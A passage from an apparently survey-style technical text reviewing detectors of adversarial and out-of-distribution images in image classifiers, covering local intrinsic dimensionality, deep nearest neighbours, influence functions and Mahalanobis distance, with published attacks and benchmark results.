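Ma and colleagues acknowledged that this is an intuition, not a proof. They cited an earlier theorem showing that a nearest-neighbour classifier becomes easier to fool as the LID around an image increases. But the theorem concerns how vulnerable an image is before an attack, whereas the detector relies on the LID being high afterwards. In *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021) observed that researchers had mostly used LID as a practical tool, often without fully explaining why it could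 detect adversarial inputs.

### The detector

Ma and colleagues fitted the detector as follows:

1. Take a minibatch of 100 ordinary images. Make an adversarial copy and a noisy copy of each, as Feinman and colleagues did.
2. Run all the images through the classifier and record the features at every layer.
3. At each layer, find the k nearest neighbours of every image among the 100 ordinary ones, and calculate its LID from their distances.
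4. Fit a logistic regression on these values, with one value per layer for each image. Noisy images again count as ordinary.

To check a new input, the detector compares it with a minibatch of ordinary training images and passes the resulting LIDs to the logistic regression. Ma and colleagues counted every operation in the network as a layer, including pooling, dropout and the final softmax. Their 12-layer CIFAR-10 network had 26 layers by this count.

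Ma and colleagues set k to 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to 30 for SVHN, choosing the values with the highest average AUROC over all the attacks. The detector is therefore supervised, since both k and the layer weights depend on known attacks.

The small minibatches reduce computation, because the detector does not have to search the whole training set, but they make the estimates noisy. Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues (2022) noted that estimators of intrinsic dimension generally need neighbourhoods of hundreds of points. *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection* (Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper, 2022) gives the estimator's variance as the squared LID divided by the number of neighbours. With 20 neighbours, the standard deviation is about 22% of the LID, so a true value of 30 would typically give estimates between about 23 and 37. Ma and colleagues knew that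 the estimates were unstable but found that the logistic regression compensated for this. Minibatches of 1,000 images raised the best AUROC further.

Small minibatches also make the estimate less local. A random minibatch of 100 images from ten classes contains about ten images of each class, so the 20 nearest neighbours of any image, even an ordinary one, must include about ten from other classes. At that scale, the LID depends heavily on how the classes are arranged around the image and may have little to do with the dimension of a surface.

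On CIFAR-10, the LID did not separate Carlini-Wagner images from ordinary ones at the convolutional layers. It began to separate them at the fully connected layers near the end of the network, and the difference was clearest at the softmax layer, where the features are the ten class probabilities. Suppose the classifier is nearly certain about every image in the minibatch. An ordinary image then has about ten neighbours of its own class at a distance of, say, 0.01 and ten from other classes at about 1.41, so its LID is about 0.4. An adversarial image that has barely crossed the boundary has a probability of about 50% for each of two classes, so all 20 images of those classes are about 0.71 away. If these distances differ by no more than 2%, the LID is about 50 or more.

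In this simplified case, a high LID at the softmax layer mainly shows that the classifier is undecided between two classes. An adversarial image with a high-confidence wrong label would have a softmax output close to those of images in the wrong class, and its LID would be similar to theirs. The detector also uses other layers, which might still help it detect such an image.

### Results on known attacks

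Ma and colleagues fitted and tested a separate detector for each attack, and compared it with a logistic regression on density and dropout uncertainty ("D+D" in the table). The table gives the AUROC of both methods, with noisy images counted as ordinary.

| Attack | MNIST, D+D | MNIST, LID | CIFAR-10, D+D | CIFAR-10, LID | SVHN, D+D | SVHN, LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 82.43% | 96.89% | 70.40% | 82.38% | 86.86% | 97.61% |
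| BIM, stopped at the boundary | 99.20% | 99.60% | 81.33% | 82.51% | 83.63% | 87.55% |
| BIM, continued past it | 98.81% | 99.83% | 98.90% | 99.78% | 99.52% | 99.72% |
| JSMA | 90.12% | 92.24% | 88.91% | 95.87% | 93.19% | 95.07% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 95.35% | 99.24% | 93.77% | 98.94% | 90.66% | 97.60% |

LID outperformed the older detector in all 15 comparisons. The most impressive result at the time was on the Carlini-Wagner attack, the strongest of the five, where LID raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 93.77% to 98.94%. Several margins were about one percentage point or less, partly because the older detector's AUROC was already close to 100%, although Ma and colleagues described the margins as large throughout. On CIFAR-10, a detector fitted only on FGSM images still had an AUROC of at least 82% on each of the other attacks.

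Adversarial images tended to have higher LIDs than ordinary ones, but how well this difference distinguished them varied considerably between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the early-stopping BIM attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack both made small changes, with average distances of 0.48 and 0.37, but the AUROC was 82.5% for BIM and 98.9% for Carlini-Wagner. Lorenz and colleagues later saw a similar pattern on a larger CIFAR-10 network.

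Ma and colleagues used each attack with its default settings and did not search for stronger versions. Their Carlini-Wagner images were low-confidence, just past the decision boundary. They left the effect of the confidence setting to future work.

### The adaptive test that failed

Ma and colleagues did test an attacker who knew about the detector. They took the objective that had defeated kernel density and replaced the density term with one that rewards a low LID:

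minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + α · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ(LID(x′)))

The LID here comes from the layer just before the softmax. Ma and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 ordinary images from each dataset, searching for a suitable α between 0.001 and 1,000,000 for each image.

Against a detector that used only that one layer, the attack failed on 100% of the MNIST images, 95.7% of the CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of the SVHN images. Against the full detector, it failed every time on all three datasets, but this was a weaker test because the attack was not designed to lower the LID at the other layers. Ma and colleagues concluded that adding LID to the attacker's objective did not make detection harder, in contrast to what Carlini and Wagner had found for density.

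Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, drew a different conclusion from the same result. They examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, including LID, and found that seven resisted attack only because they interfered with the gradients that attackers rely on. One warning sign is an attack that fails even with no limit on how much it may change the image, since it could in principle turn the image into an ordinary photograph of another class, which any usable detector must accept. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no such limit, so a failure rate near 100% suggested that the search had got stuck.

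The cause was the nearest-neighbour step. While the neighbours stay the same, the LID is a smooth function of the image, and its gradient gives a direction that lowers it. But the neighbours change as the image moves. An attack on a photograph of a cat may start with mostly cats as neighbours, so the first gradients lower the LID relative to those cats. If the attack's target label is "dog", the image will probably end up among dogs, where its LID depends on distances those gradients did not include. Athalye and colleagues found that the images produced this way either kept their correct label or still had a LID high enough for the detector to flag them.

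Kernel density had not caused this difficulty because it adds up contributions from a fixed set of training images. The sum changes smoothly as the input image changes, so the gradient remains a useful guide.

### High-confidence adversarial examples

Athalye and colleagues made high-confidence adversarial examples with an oblivious attack, without trying to repair the gradient. An oblivious attack should be easier to detect than an adaptive one. They tested two versions of the detector, one they had fitted themselves on FGSM images and one that Ma and colleagues had fitted on Carlini-Wagner images.

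The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2% while changing no pixel value by more than 0.015, or about 4/255. The detector accepted 97% of these adversarial images as benign. It accepted 98% of unmodified test images, so it flagged adversarial images at a rate of 3% and ordinary ones at a rate of 2%, which is almost no better than chance. (The summary table in the same paper lists an accuracy of 5% at a limit of 0.031, without explaining the difference.)

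This attack differed in two ways from the one Ma and colleagues used to fit the detector. It was designed to produce images that the classifier labels with high confidence, and it kept the largest change to any pixel small rather than the overall Euclidean distance. The experiment does not show how much each difference contributed, or whether the detector would have worked if its designers had included high-confidence images when fitting it.

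### Fitting on high-confidence examples

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested that in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*. They used the networks and default detector settings from Ma and colleagues, and attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They varied the attack's confidence setting, κ, from 0 to 40, where κ is the lead in logits that the attack requires for the wrong class.

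In the matched test, they fitted a new detector for each value of κ, using the same attack and the same κ as in the test. A real defender would rarely know this much. In the mixed test, they fitted one detector per attack on images from all five values of κ. The results for the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

| κ | AUROC, matched | Detection rate, matched | AUROC, mixed | Detection rate, mixed |
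|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.05% | 89.17% | 84.18% | 44.58% |
| 10 | 93.87% | 65.35% | 83.18% | 43.05% |
| 20 | 83.24% | 43.18% | 82.24% | 42.67% |
| 30 | 82.87% | 43.31% | 82.00% | 43.69% |
| 40 | 82.87% | 40.38% | 82.09% | 41.65% |

The AUROC at κ = 0 is close to the 98.94% in the original experiment. At κ = 20 it fell to about 83%, and more than half of the attacks went undetected even though the detector had trained on the same kind of image. Lu and colleagues do not report the false positive rate at which they measured their detection rates, so the AUROC is safer to compare with other work.

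Training the detector on mixed confidence levels did not improve detection of high-confidence images and removed most of the advantage on low-confidence ones. Lu and colleagues found this surprising, since the mixed detector had five times as many adversarial images to learn from. This may be because logistic regression gives each layer a single weight. If low-confidence images have unusually high LIDs at some layer and high-confidence images do not, no single weight for that layer suits both.

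On MNIST, the matched detector's AUROC started lower, at 89.2% for κ = 0, about ten points below the original result. It fell to 77.8% at κ = 30, then rose to 81.9% at κ = 40. The Carlini-Wagner images that Ma and colleagues made from MNIST had an average distance of 4.21 from the originals, about twice the 2.05 that Carlini and Wagner needed on their own network. The larger changes may have made those images easier to detect.

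Factors other than confidence also affected detection. Lu and colleagues tested the elastic-net attack (EAD), which adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes to the Carlini-Wagner objective. At κ = 0, which gives low-confidence images, the matched detector was fitted on the same attack with the same settings. On CIFAR-10, it caught 89% of the Carlini-Wagner images but only 43% of the EAD images, or 65% when EAD selected its final images by the sum of absolute changes alone. In the original experiment, the continued BIM attack produced images well past the boundary, yet a detector fitted on them had an AUROC of 99.8%. Its changes to CIFAR-10 images were about nine times as large as those of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which may be why the images were easy to detect.

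In a final experiment, Lu and colleagues tested attackers who had no access to the target network. They made adversarial images on a different network and gave them to the target, whose detector they had again fitted on the same attack and the same κ. With EAD at κ = 40 on MNIST, the target's accuracy fell to 1.8%, and the detector flagged 31% of the images. About two thirds of the images therefore both fooled the classifier and passed the detector. On CIFAR-10 the attack transferred less well. The classifier labelled 69% of the images correctly and the detector flagged 23%, while about 19% both fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

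### A description of adversarial regions or a defence

Ma and colleagues wrote that their main goal was to characterise adversarial examples, and that a pure defence would need stronger assumptions about the attacker. They presented the detector as a baseline to show how much information the LID contains, and told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defence. Athalye and colleagues reported this but tested the detector anyway, because readers would wonder whether it worked as a defence and the original paper had included an adaptive test in its favour.

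Ma and colleagues argued that adversarial regions have higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) than the regions where ordinary images lie. If the detector accepts images from a standard oblivious attack almost as often as ordinary ones, high LID cannot be a reliable mark of adversarial regions in general. Athalye and colleagues asked whether high LID was fundamental to all adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks. The results of Lu and colleagues favour the by-product explanation, because detection depended strongly on both the attack's confidence setting and how the size of the change to the image was measured.

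Lorenz and colleagues argued that LID loses useful detail by averaging the k log-ratios into one number, since different patterns of distances can have the same average. Their version, multiLID, keeps all k values from each layer and replaces the logistic regression with a non-linear classifier such as a random forest. They tested it against six attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet. For each attack, they fitted the detector on 1,600 clean and 1,600 attacked images, and it separated clean from attacked test images perfectly. Some of these attacks, including PGD, push images well past the boundary, so the result suggests that the original detector made poor use of the distances. But the attacks targeted only the classifier, and the detector had been trained on examples of the same attack, so the result does not show that multiLID would withstand an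 adaptive attacker.

Researchers still build on the original finding. *GradID* (2025) measures the intrinsic dimension of a network's gradients instead of its features, and credits the earlier LID detector with "strong performance against white-box attacks". The detector did perform well against the attacks in the original experiments, which had full access to the classifier, but not against the high-confidence images of Athalye and colleagues. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) applies LID layer by layer to speech networks, comparing adversarial changes with harmless noise of similar strength. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) applies it to prompts written to manipulate language models, and cautions that the choice of features and reference points strongly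 affects what LID values mean.

*GLID* (Yang and Liu, 2026) uses LID to detect computer-generated faces without a reference minibatch. It divides a single image of a face into 256 patches and estimates the LID from the distances between the patches' features. LID showed no uniform rise or fall. Images from one family of generators differed most from real photographs at the network's last layer, and images from another did so in the middle layers. LID alone had an AUROC of 79% on fully generated faces but only 55% on face swaps, where most of the photograph is real.

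## Deep nearest neighbours (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018, and later versions)

Unlike the LID detector, which uses only the distances to an image's neighbours, the DkNN method in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) uses their labels. It finds the training images closest to an input at each layer of the network and, for each candidate label, counts how many of them have a different label. An ordinary picture of a panda should have mostly pandas as neighbours at every layer. A panda image altered to be classified as a gibbon should have mostly pandas as neighbours in the early layers and mostly gibbons in the later ones, so no single label will fit its neighbours at every layer.

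Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on both adversarial and OOD inputs. DkNN is a clean-data detector because it needs only ordinary labelled images, unlike the detectors of Feinman et al. and Ma et al.

### From neighbours' labels to credibility

For an input x, DkNN works as follows:

1. Run x through the network and record its features at every layer.
2. At each layer, find the k training images with the most similar features. Papernot and McDaniel used k = 75 and measured similarity by the angle between feature vectors. Early layers can have tens of thousands of features, so they used an approximate search based on hashing.
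3. For each possible label j, count the neighbours at all layers whose label is not j. The total, α(x, j), is called the nonconformity.
4. Compare this total with the totals for a calibration set, which consists of ordinary labelled images held out from training. Each calibration image's total is calculated for its true label.

The comparison gives a p-value for each label:

p_j(x) = share of calibration images whose total is at least α(x, j)

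DkNN predicts the label with the highest p-value, and that p-value is the input's credibility. Low credibility means even the predicted label has little support among the training images.

Suppose a network has three layers and the calibration set has ten images, with totals of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5. For the label "panda", an input has 1 disagreeing neighbour at the first layer, 0 at the second and 1 at the third, so its total is 2. Four of the ten calibration images have a total of 2 or more, which gives a p-value of 0.4. If no other label has a higher p-value, DkNN predicts "panda" with a credibility of 0.4. An input whose lowest total for any label is 9 gets a credibility of 0, because no calibration image has a total that high.

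DkNN chooses its own label, which can differ from the network's. This hardly affected accuracy on ordinary images. DkNN scored 99.1% on MNIST, compared with 99.2% for the network alone. The scores were 90.9% and 90.6% on SVHN, and 93.6% and 93.4% on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes.

DkNN uses distances only to find the neighbours. An OOD image far from all the training data still has 75 nearest neighbours at each layer, and if most of them share a label, its credibility will be high. The method therefore relies on such images having neighbours from several classes.

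### What the calibration guarantees

The comparison with a calibration set comes from conformal prediction, a general method for attaching p-values to a classifier's outputs. Its guarantee requires the new input and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from a single source meet this condition.

The new image's total for its true label is then equally likely to take any rank among the calibration totals, apart from ties. Papernot and McDaniel used 750 calibration images for MNIST and SVHN. With that many images, the probability that the true label's p-value is 5% or less is at most 38/751, or about 5.1%. Credibility is the highest p-value of any label, so it cannot be lower than the true label's. A detector that flags inputs with a credibility of 5% or less therefore has an average false positive rate of at most about 5%.

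The guarantee does not cover how many abnormal inputs the detector will catch. An attacker designs an image instead of drawing it at random, and an OOD image comes from a different source, so neither is exchangeable with the calibration images. Their credibility could be high or low, and only experiments can show which. The limit on false positives can fail if ordinary images change after calibration, for example because a new camera takes them.

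### Tests on OOD and adversarial images

Papernot and McDaniel compared DkNN's average credibility on OOD inputs with the network's average softmax confidence. For a network trained on MNIST digits, credibility averaged 6% and confidence 33% on images of the letters A to J. On digits rotated by 45 degrees, the averages were 9% and 31%. For a network trained on SVHN house numbers, the averages were 15% and 52% on CIFAR-10 photographs, and 18% and 33% on rotated house numbers.

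These averages show that DkNN gave OOD images low scores, but they do not give a detection rate. Softmax confidence was above 80% for most ordinary images, whereas DkNN's credibility score varied much more, especially on SVHN. Some ordinary house numbers therefore also had low credibility, and the averages do not show how much their scores overlapped with those of the OOD images.

For adversarial inputs, Papernot and McDaniel first measured how often DkNN recovered the correct label:

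| Attack | MNIST, network | MNIST, DkNN | SVHN, network | SVHN, DkNN | GTSRB, network | GTSRB, DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.1% | 54.9% | 9.3% | 28.6% | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| BIM | 0.7% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 17.9% | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% | 4.7% | 80.5% | 3.0% | 74.5% |

DkNN corrected most of the Carlini-Wagner images because their neighbours in the early layers still had the original label and outnumbered those in the later layers. But the attack's confidence setting was 0, so the images were only just past the decision boundary. DkNN still mislabelled more than 80% of the BIM images. Papernot and McDaniel suggested that BIM gives images some real characteristics of the wrong class.

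When DkNN predicts the wrong label, only a low credibility score can flag the error. Most attacked traffic signs had a credibility below 50%, while the softmax often gave FGSM and BIM images more than 90% confidence in a wrong label. However, a 50% threshold would be impractical because it could reject up to half of ordinary images. Papernot and McDaniel did not report a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate.

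High credibility was informative on ordinary images. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images where DkNN's prediction had high credibility but differed from the dataset's label. In MNIST and SVHN, they found several that were mislabelled or ambiguous.

### Papernot and McDaniel's attack on the features

Papernot and McDaniel also tested an attacker who knew about DkNN and had its training data. They used a method from Sabour and colleagues that makes one image's features imitate another's. For each test image, the attack chose a guide image g, which was the image from another class with the closest first-layer features. It then solved

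minimise ‖f₁(x′) − f₁(g)‖, with no pixel changing by more than ε

where f₁ gives the first layer's features. If the two images match at the first layer, they should also match at later layers and have similar neighbours throughout.

The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with ε = 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN images with ε = 0.1, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Papernot and McDaniel considered DkNN robust to it because the successful images looked ambiguous or now resembled the wrong digit. They judged this by eye, and if people would still read many of the images correctly, a 70% success rate means DkNN gives little protection. The attack also tried to copy one particular image's features, which is unnecessary because an attacker only needs enough neighbours with the wrong label.

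### A differentiable neighbour count

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, attacked the neighbour count directly. A training image is either among the 75 nearest or not, so the count stays constant under small changes to the input and then jumps. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show an attacker how to change the input.

Their solution was to replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, the sigmoid σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−4u)). The attack chooses m training images x_i from one wrong class and solves

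minimise Σ_i Σ_λ σ(‖f_λ(x_i) − f_λ(x′)‖ − η_λ)

where λ runs over the layers. The threshold η_λ approximates the distance within which an image counts as a neighbour. It is the average distance from a training image to its k-th nearest neighbour at that layer. A chosen image 0.5 inside the threshold adds 0.12 to the sum, and one 0.5 outside adds 0.88. Minimising the sum therefore moves the input until many images of the wrong class are within range. Images already well inside add almost nothing, so the attack does not waste effort bringing them closer.

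Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt DkNN on MNIST with the same network design and k = 75. Their version labelled 98.8% of ordinary digits correctly, with an average credibility of 66%. They compared their attack with Papernot and McDaniel's under three kinds of limit. In the table, distance is the Euclidean distance from the original image, and the last two columns are averages over successful attacks.

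| Limit on the change | Attack | Accuracy afterwards | Distance | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per pixel | Papernot and McDaniel | 88.9% | 2.66 | 8.1% |
| 0.2 per pixel | Sitawarin and Wagner | 17.4% | 3.48 | 10.4% |
| Distance of about 3.5 | Papernot and McDaniel | 50.0% | 3.44 | 13.9% |
| Distance of about 3.5 | Sitawarin and Wagner | 0.6% | 3.38 | 37.6% |
| Penalty on distance only | Papernot and McDaniel | 16.0% | 3.46 | 1.9% |
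| Penalty on distance only | Sitawarin and Wagner | 0.0% | 2.16 | 4.8% |

The earlier attack had made DkNN look robust to changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, but the new one reduced its accuracy to 17.4% at that limit and to zero at 0.3 per pixel. The changes limited by distance sometimes visibly altered the digit, such as by leaving a small gap in the loop of a 6 that made it look more like a 5. Those limited per pixel usually spread over the whole image and did not noticeably alter the digit.

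Rejecting images with credibility below 10% still caught 72% of the adversarial images made with a limit of 0.2 per pixel and 57% of those made with 0.3. The other 43% at the higher limit passed, and DkNN mislabelled all of them, even though Sitawarin and Wagner had not designed the attack to raise credibility. The threshold also reduced accuracy on ordinary digits from 98.8% to 91.2%, counting rejected images as errors. This is about the expected loss, since a 10% threshold can reject up to about 10% of ordinary images. A defender who tolerated only 5% false positives would have to lower the threshold and would miss more attacks.

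### The cost of high credibility

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) improved their attack a year later in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, where they looked for the smallest change that would fool DkNN. They replaced the sigmoid with a function that is zero when a chosen image is close enough and grows steadily with distance beyond that point. The attack updated the threshold and the chosen images as the input moved, and pushed the input away from images of the correct class. To avoid getting stuck, it made several attempts, some starting from nearby images of other classes.

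The new attack fooled DkNN on all 100 MNIST digits tested, at an average distance of 1.75 from the original images, compared with 1.99 for the 2019 version of the attack. A Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the network alone at 1.40, so the distance was about 25% greater with DkNN. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images with their correct labels, raised the distance for the network alone to 2.83. The distance was only 2.46 with DkNN added to the adversarially trained network, perhaps partly because the attacks differed.

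The smallest changes produced very low credibility, so Sitawarin and Wagner required the attack to reach higher credibility. The average distance was 3.39 when at least 98% of the neighbours had to come from the wrong class (a credibility of at least 27.5%), and 4.03 when all of them had to (a credibility of 100%). People could clearly see changes of this size, and the images had taken on features of the wrong digit. Sitawarin and Wagner concluded that credibility might be a good filter for MNIST, but cautioned that a better attack could prove them wrong.

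Even the lower of these targets was stricter than a practical detector would be, since a threshold of 27.5% could reject more than a quarter of ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner needed perturbations of similar size to defeat kernel density and dropout uncertainty on MNIST, but they defeated dropout on CIFAR-10 without visibly changing the images. Sitawarin and Wagner tested DkNN only on MNIST, so their results do not show whether it would do better on colour photographs.

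### Influence functions with nearest neighbours

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, compared two ways of finding the training images behind a prediction. One is to look for the nearest neighbours in feature space. The other is the influence function, which estimates how the loss on an input x would change if a training image z counted slightly more in training:

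I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Training images that would lower the loss are "helpful" and those that would raise it are "harmful". For an ordinary input, the most helpful images also tend to be close neighbours. Cohen and colleagues found this match much weaker for adversarial inputs.

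Cohen and colleagues' detector, NNIF, finds the most helpful and most harmful training images for each input. It records their distances from the input in feature space and their ranks among its neighbours, and passes these values to a logistic regression, so the detector is supervised. It is also slow, because it calculates the influence of every training image on each new input. To make testing feasible, they used a random 10,000 of the 49,000 training images.

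They tested only adversarial inputs, using six attacks on a 34-layer ResNet. For comparison, they turned DkNN into a supervised detector by fitting a logistic regression to its p-values at the penultimate layer. On CIFAR-10, they usually set k to 4,900, the average number of training images per class, instead of the original 75. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 for detectors fitted on the attack they were tested on, then for NNIF fitted only on FGSM images.

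| Attack | DkNN, same attack | NNIF, same attack, all layers | NNIF, fitted on FGSM, all layers | NNIF, fitted on FGSM, penultimate layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87.8% | 99.96% | 99.96% | 87.8% |
| JSMA | 95.4% | 99.5% | 92.8% | 94.8% |
| DeepFool | 95.8% | 99.3% | 79.8% | 98.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.9% | 99.5% | 84.4% | 99.0% |
| PGD | 86.8% | 98.3% | 81.7% | 93.9% |
| Elastic-net | 85.2% | 95.1% | 70.0% | 87.0% |

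NNIF had a very high AUROC on attacks it had been fitted on, and using more layers improved its detection of them. But when it was fitted on FGSM alone, the all-layer version lost between 7 and 25 percentage points on the other attacks, while the penultimate-layer version lost much less.

Cohen and colleagues also designed an attack on NNIF by adding a term to the Carlini-Wagner objective that kept the altered image close to the training images most helpful for the original. NNIF's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 92.0% to 90.8%, and they concluded that it was robust to an attacker who knew the method. The test does not support such a strong conclusion, because NNIF uses the training images most helpful for the new, wrong label, so the attack did not target what NNIF measures. Keeping the altered image close to images that support the original label also makes the label harder to change.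 On SVHN, the share of attacks that changed the label fell from 96% to 46%, although NNIF's accuracy also fell, from 94.7% to 75.2%.

### Distance to the k-th neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, used neighbours for the other half of the joint task. They tested only OOD inputs, and their score ignores labels altogether. It takes the penultimate-layer features φ(x), scales them to length 1, and measures the distance to the k-th nearest training image:

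z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖, score = ‖z − z_(k)‖

A large distance means that few training images are nearby, so the score is a simple estimate of density. Sun and colleagues proved that thresholding the score matches the best possible decision rule based on that estimate. Their proof assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the regions where ordinary data are sparse, which may not be true of real OOD inputs.

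The scaling matters because ordinary images tend to have longer feature vectors than OOD images. Suppose two ordinary images have vectors of length 10 at an angle of 70 degrees, which puts them 11.5 apart. An OOD image with a vector of length 2, at right angles to one of them, is only 10.2 away from it and so looks more normal. After scaling, the distances are 1.15 and 1.41, so the OOD image is farther away. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues found that the detector missed almost every OOD image without scaling, and that scaling raised the detection rate by 61 percentage points.

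They compared their score with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from each class's average, allowing for how the features vary. They used networks with either standard training or contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. The detection rates are for a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images.

| Network | Neighbours, detection rate | Neighbours, AUROC | Mahalanobis, detection rate | Mahalanobis, AUROC |
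|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 70.9% | 94.6% | 62.1% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 88.9% | 97.9% | 83.5% | 97.2% |
| ImageNet, standard | 45.3% | 84.4% | 12.6% | 55.5% |
| ImageNet, contrastive | 61.5% | 90.9% | 36.8% | 80.1% |

Neighbour distance had the better average in every row, but the results for individual datasets were mixed. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, Mahalanobis distance had the higher detection rate on three of the five OOD datasets, including house numbers, where it detected 90.8% and neighbour distance 72.0%. Its average was lower because it did very badly on the other two. On the standard ImageNet network, neighbour distance detected 89% of texture images but only 22% of photographs of places.

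The method was practical even though it searches the training set, because searching only 1% of the ImageNet training images gave almost the same average detection rate as searching all of them.

The score does not use the predicted label, so it cannot measure whether an image is unusual for its predicted class. The good OOD results therefore do not show that it would catch adversarial images.

### Neighbour distance on recent OOD benchmarks

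Recent benchmarks separate "near" OOD images, which resemble the training classes, from "far" ones, which do not. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that detectors added to a trained classifier, such as deep nearest neighbours, often stop improving on near-OOD images.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared detectors on 11 ImageNet networks and 6 CIFAR-100 designs. They included Mahalanobis++, a version of Mahalanobis distance that also scales features to length 1. The average AUROCs were as follows:

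| Detector | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 77.2% | 85.2% | 78.1% | 75.0% |
| Neighbour distance | 76.1% | 89.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 79.9% | 92.3% | 75.4% | 81.2% |

Neighbour distance was clearly better than softmax confidence on far OOD images but no better on near ones, even though Lee and Kang gave it an advantage by choosing its k using the test data. Mahalanobis++ beat neighbour distance on both the near and far ImageNet tests, whereas Sun and colleagues had found that neighbour distance beat the older version of Mahalanobis. Feature scaling may explain part of the change.

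Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from 655 images in ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. They tried 21 detectors on eight networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. Neighbour distance was not the best detector on any network, and versions of Mahalanobis distance had the highest detection rate on six. The best combination of detector and network caught only 35.6% of the OOD images while accepting 95% of ordinary ones.

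Neighbour distance can work better with different features. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes each input by how the network's output changes when its weights vary slightly, and measures the distance to neighbours. On far OOD images, this gave an AUROC of 93.9% for CIFAR-10 and 86.2% for CIFAR-100, higher than the standard detectors in the comparison. On near OOD images, the AUROC was 85.2% for CIFAR-10 and 76.9% for CIFAR-100, which did not beat the best standard detectors.

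## Mahalanobis distance in feature space (Lee and colleagues, 2018)

Lee and colleagues aimed to detect both adversarial and OOD inputs with a single score. They noted that most earlier researchers had tested their detectors on only one of the two, and they knew of no detector that worked well on both. They reported that their detector outperformed the best existing methods at each task.

The method is closely related to kernel density, which compares an input with every training image of the predicted class. Lee and colleagues instead summarise each class by its average features and measure the input's distance from the nearest average. They use Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the features normally vary little.

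### From class averages to a score

The detector needs two things from the training images. One is the average feature vector μ_c of each class c. The other is the covariance matrix S, which records how much each feature varies around its class average and how the features vary together:

S = (1/N) Σ_i (f(x_i) − μ_c(i)) (f(x_i) − μ_c(i))ᵀ

Here f(x_i) is the feature vector of training image x_i, c(i) is its class, and N is the number of training images. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input x to class c is

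d_c²(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The score is the smallest of these distances over all classes, and a large value marks the input as abnormal.

Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25, and a class's average is (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the average in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. A value of 2 is one standard deviation from the average for the first feature, which is common, but four standard deviations for the second, which is very unusual.

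All classes share one covariance matrix, partly because a separate one for each class would need far more data. The ResNet used in these experiments has 512 features at its penultimate layer, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 images in 512 dimensions has no inverse, so the distance would be undefined. With a shared matrix, all 50,000 training images contribute to the estimate.

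### Why a softmax classifier suggests a Gaussian model

Lee and colleagues justified the score by assuming that the features of each class c follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and covariance S. The log of the probability density for class c is then −½ d_c²(x) plus a constant that is the same for every class. Ranking inputs by their distance to the nearest class is therefore the same as ranking them by their density under the class that fits them best.

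The assumption has a link to the softmax. If class c makes up a share β_c of the data, Bayes' rule makes its probability proportional to β_c · exp(−½ d_c²). Multiplying out the squared distance gives three terms:

d_c² = fᵀS⁻¹f − 2 μ_cᵀS⁻¹f + μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c

The term fᵀS⁻¹f is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. What remains is

p(c | f) = exp(w_c · f + b_c) / Σ_j exp(w_j · f + b_j)

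with w_c = S⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c + log β_c. This is exactly the form of a softmax classifier.

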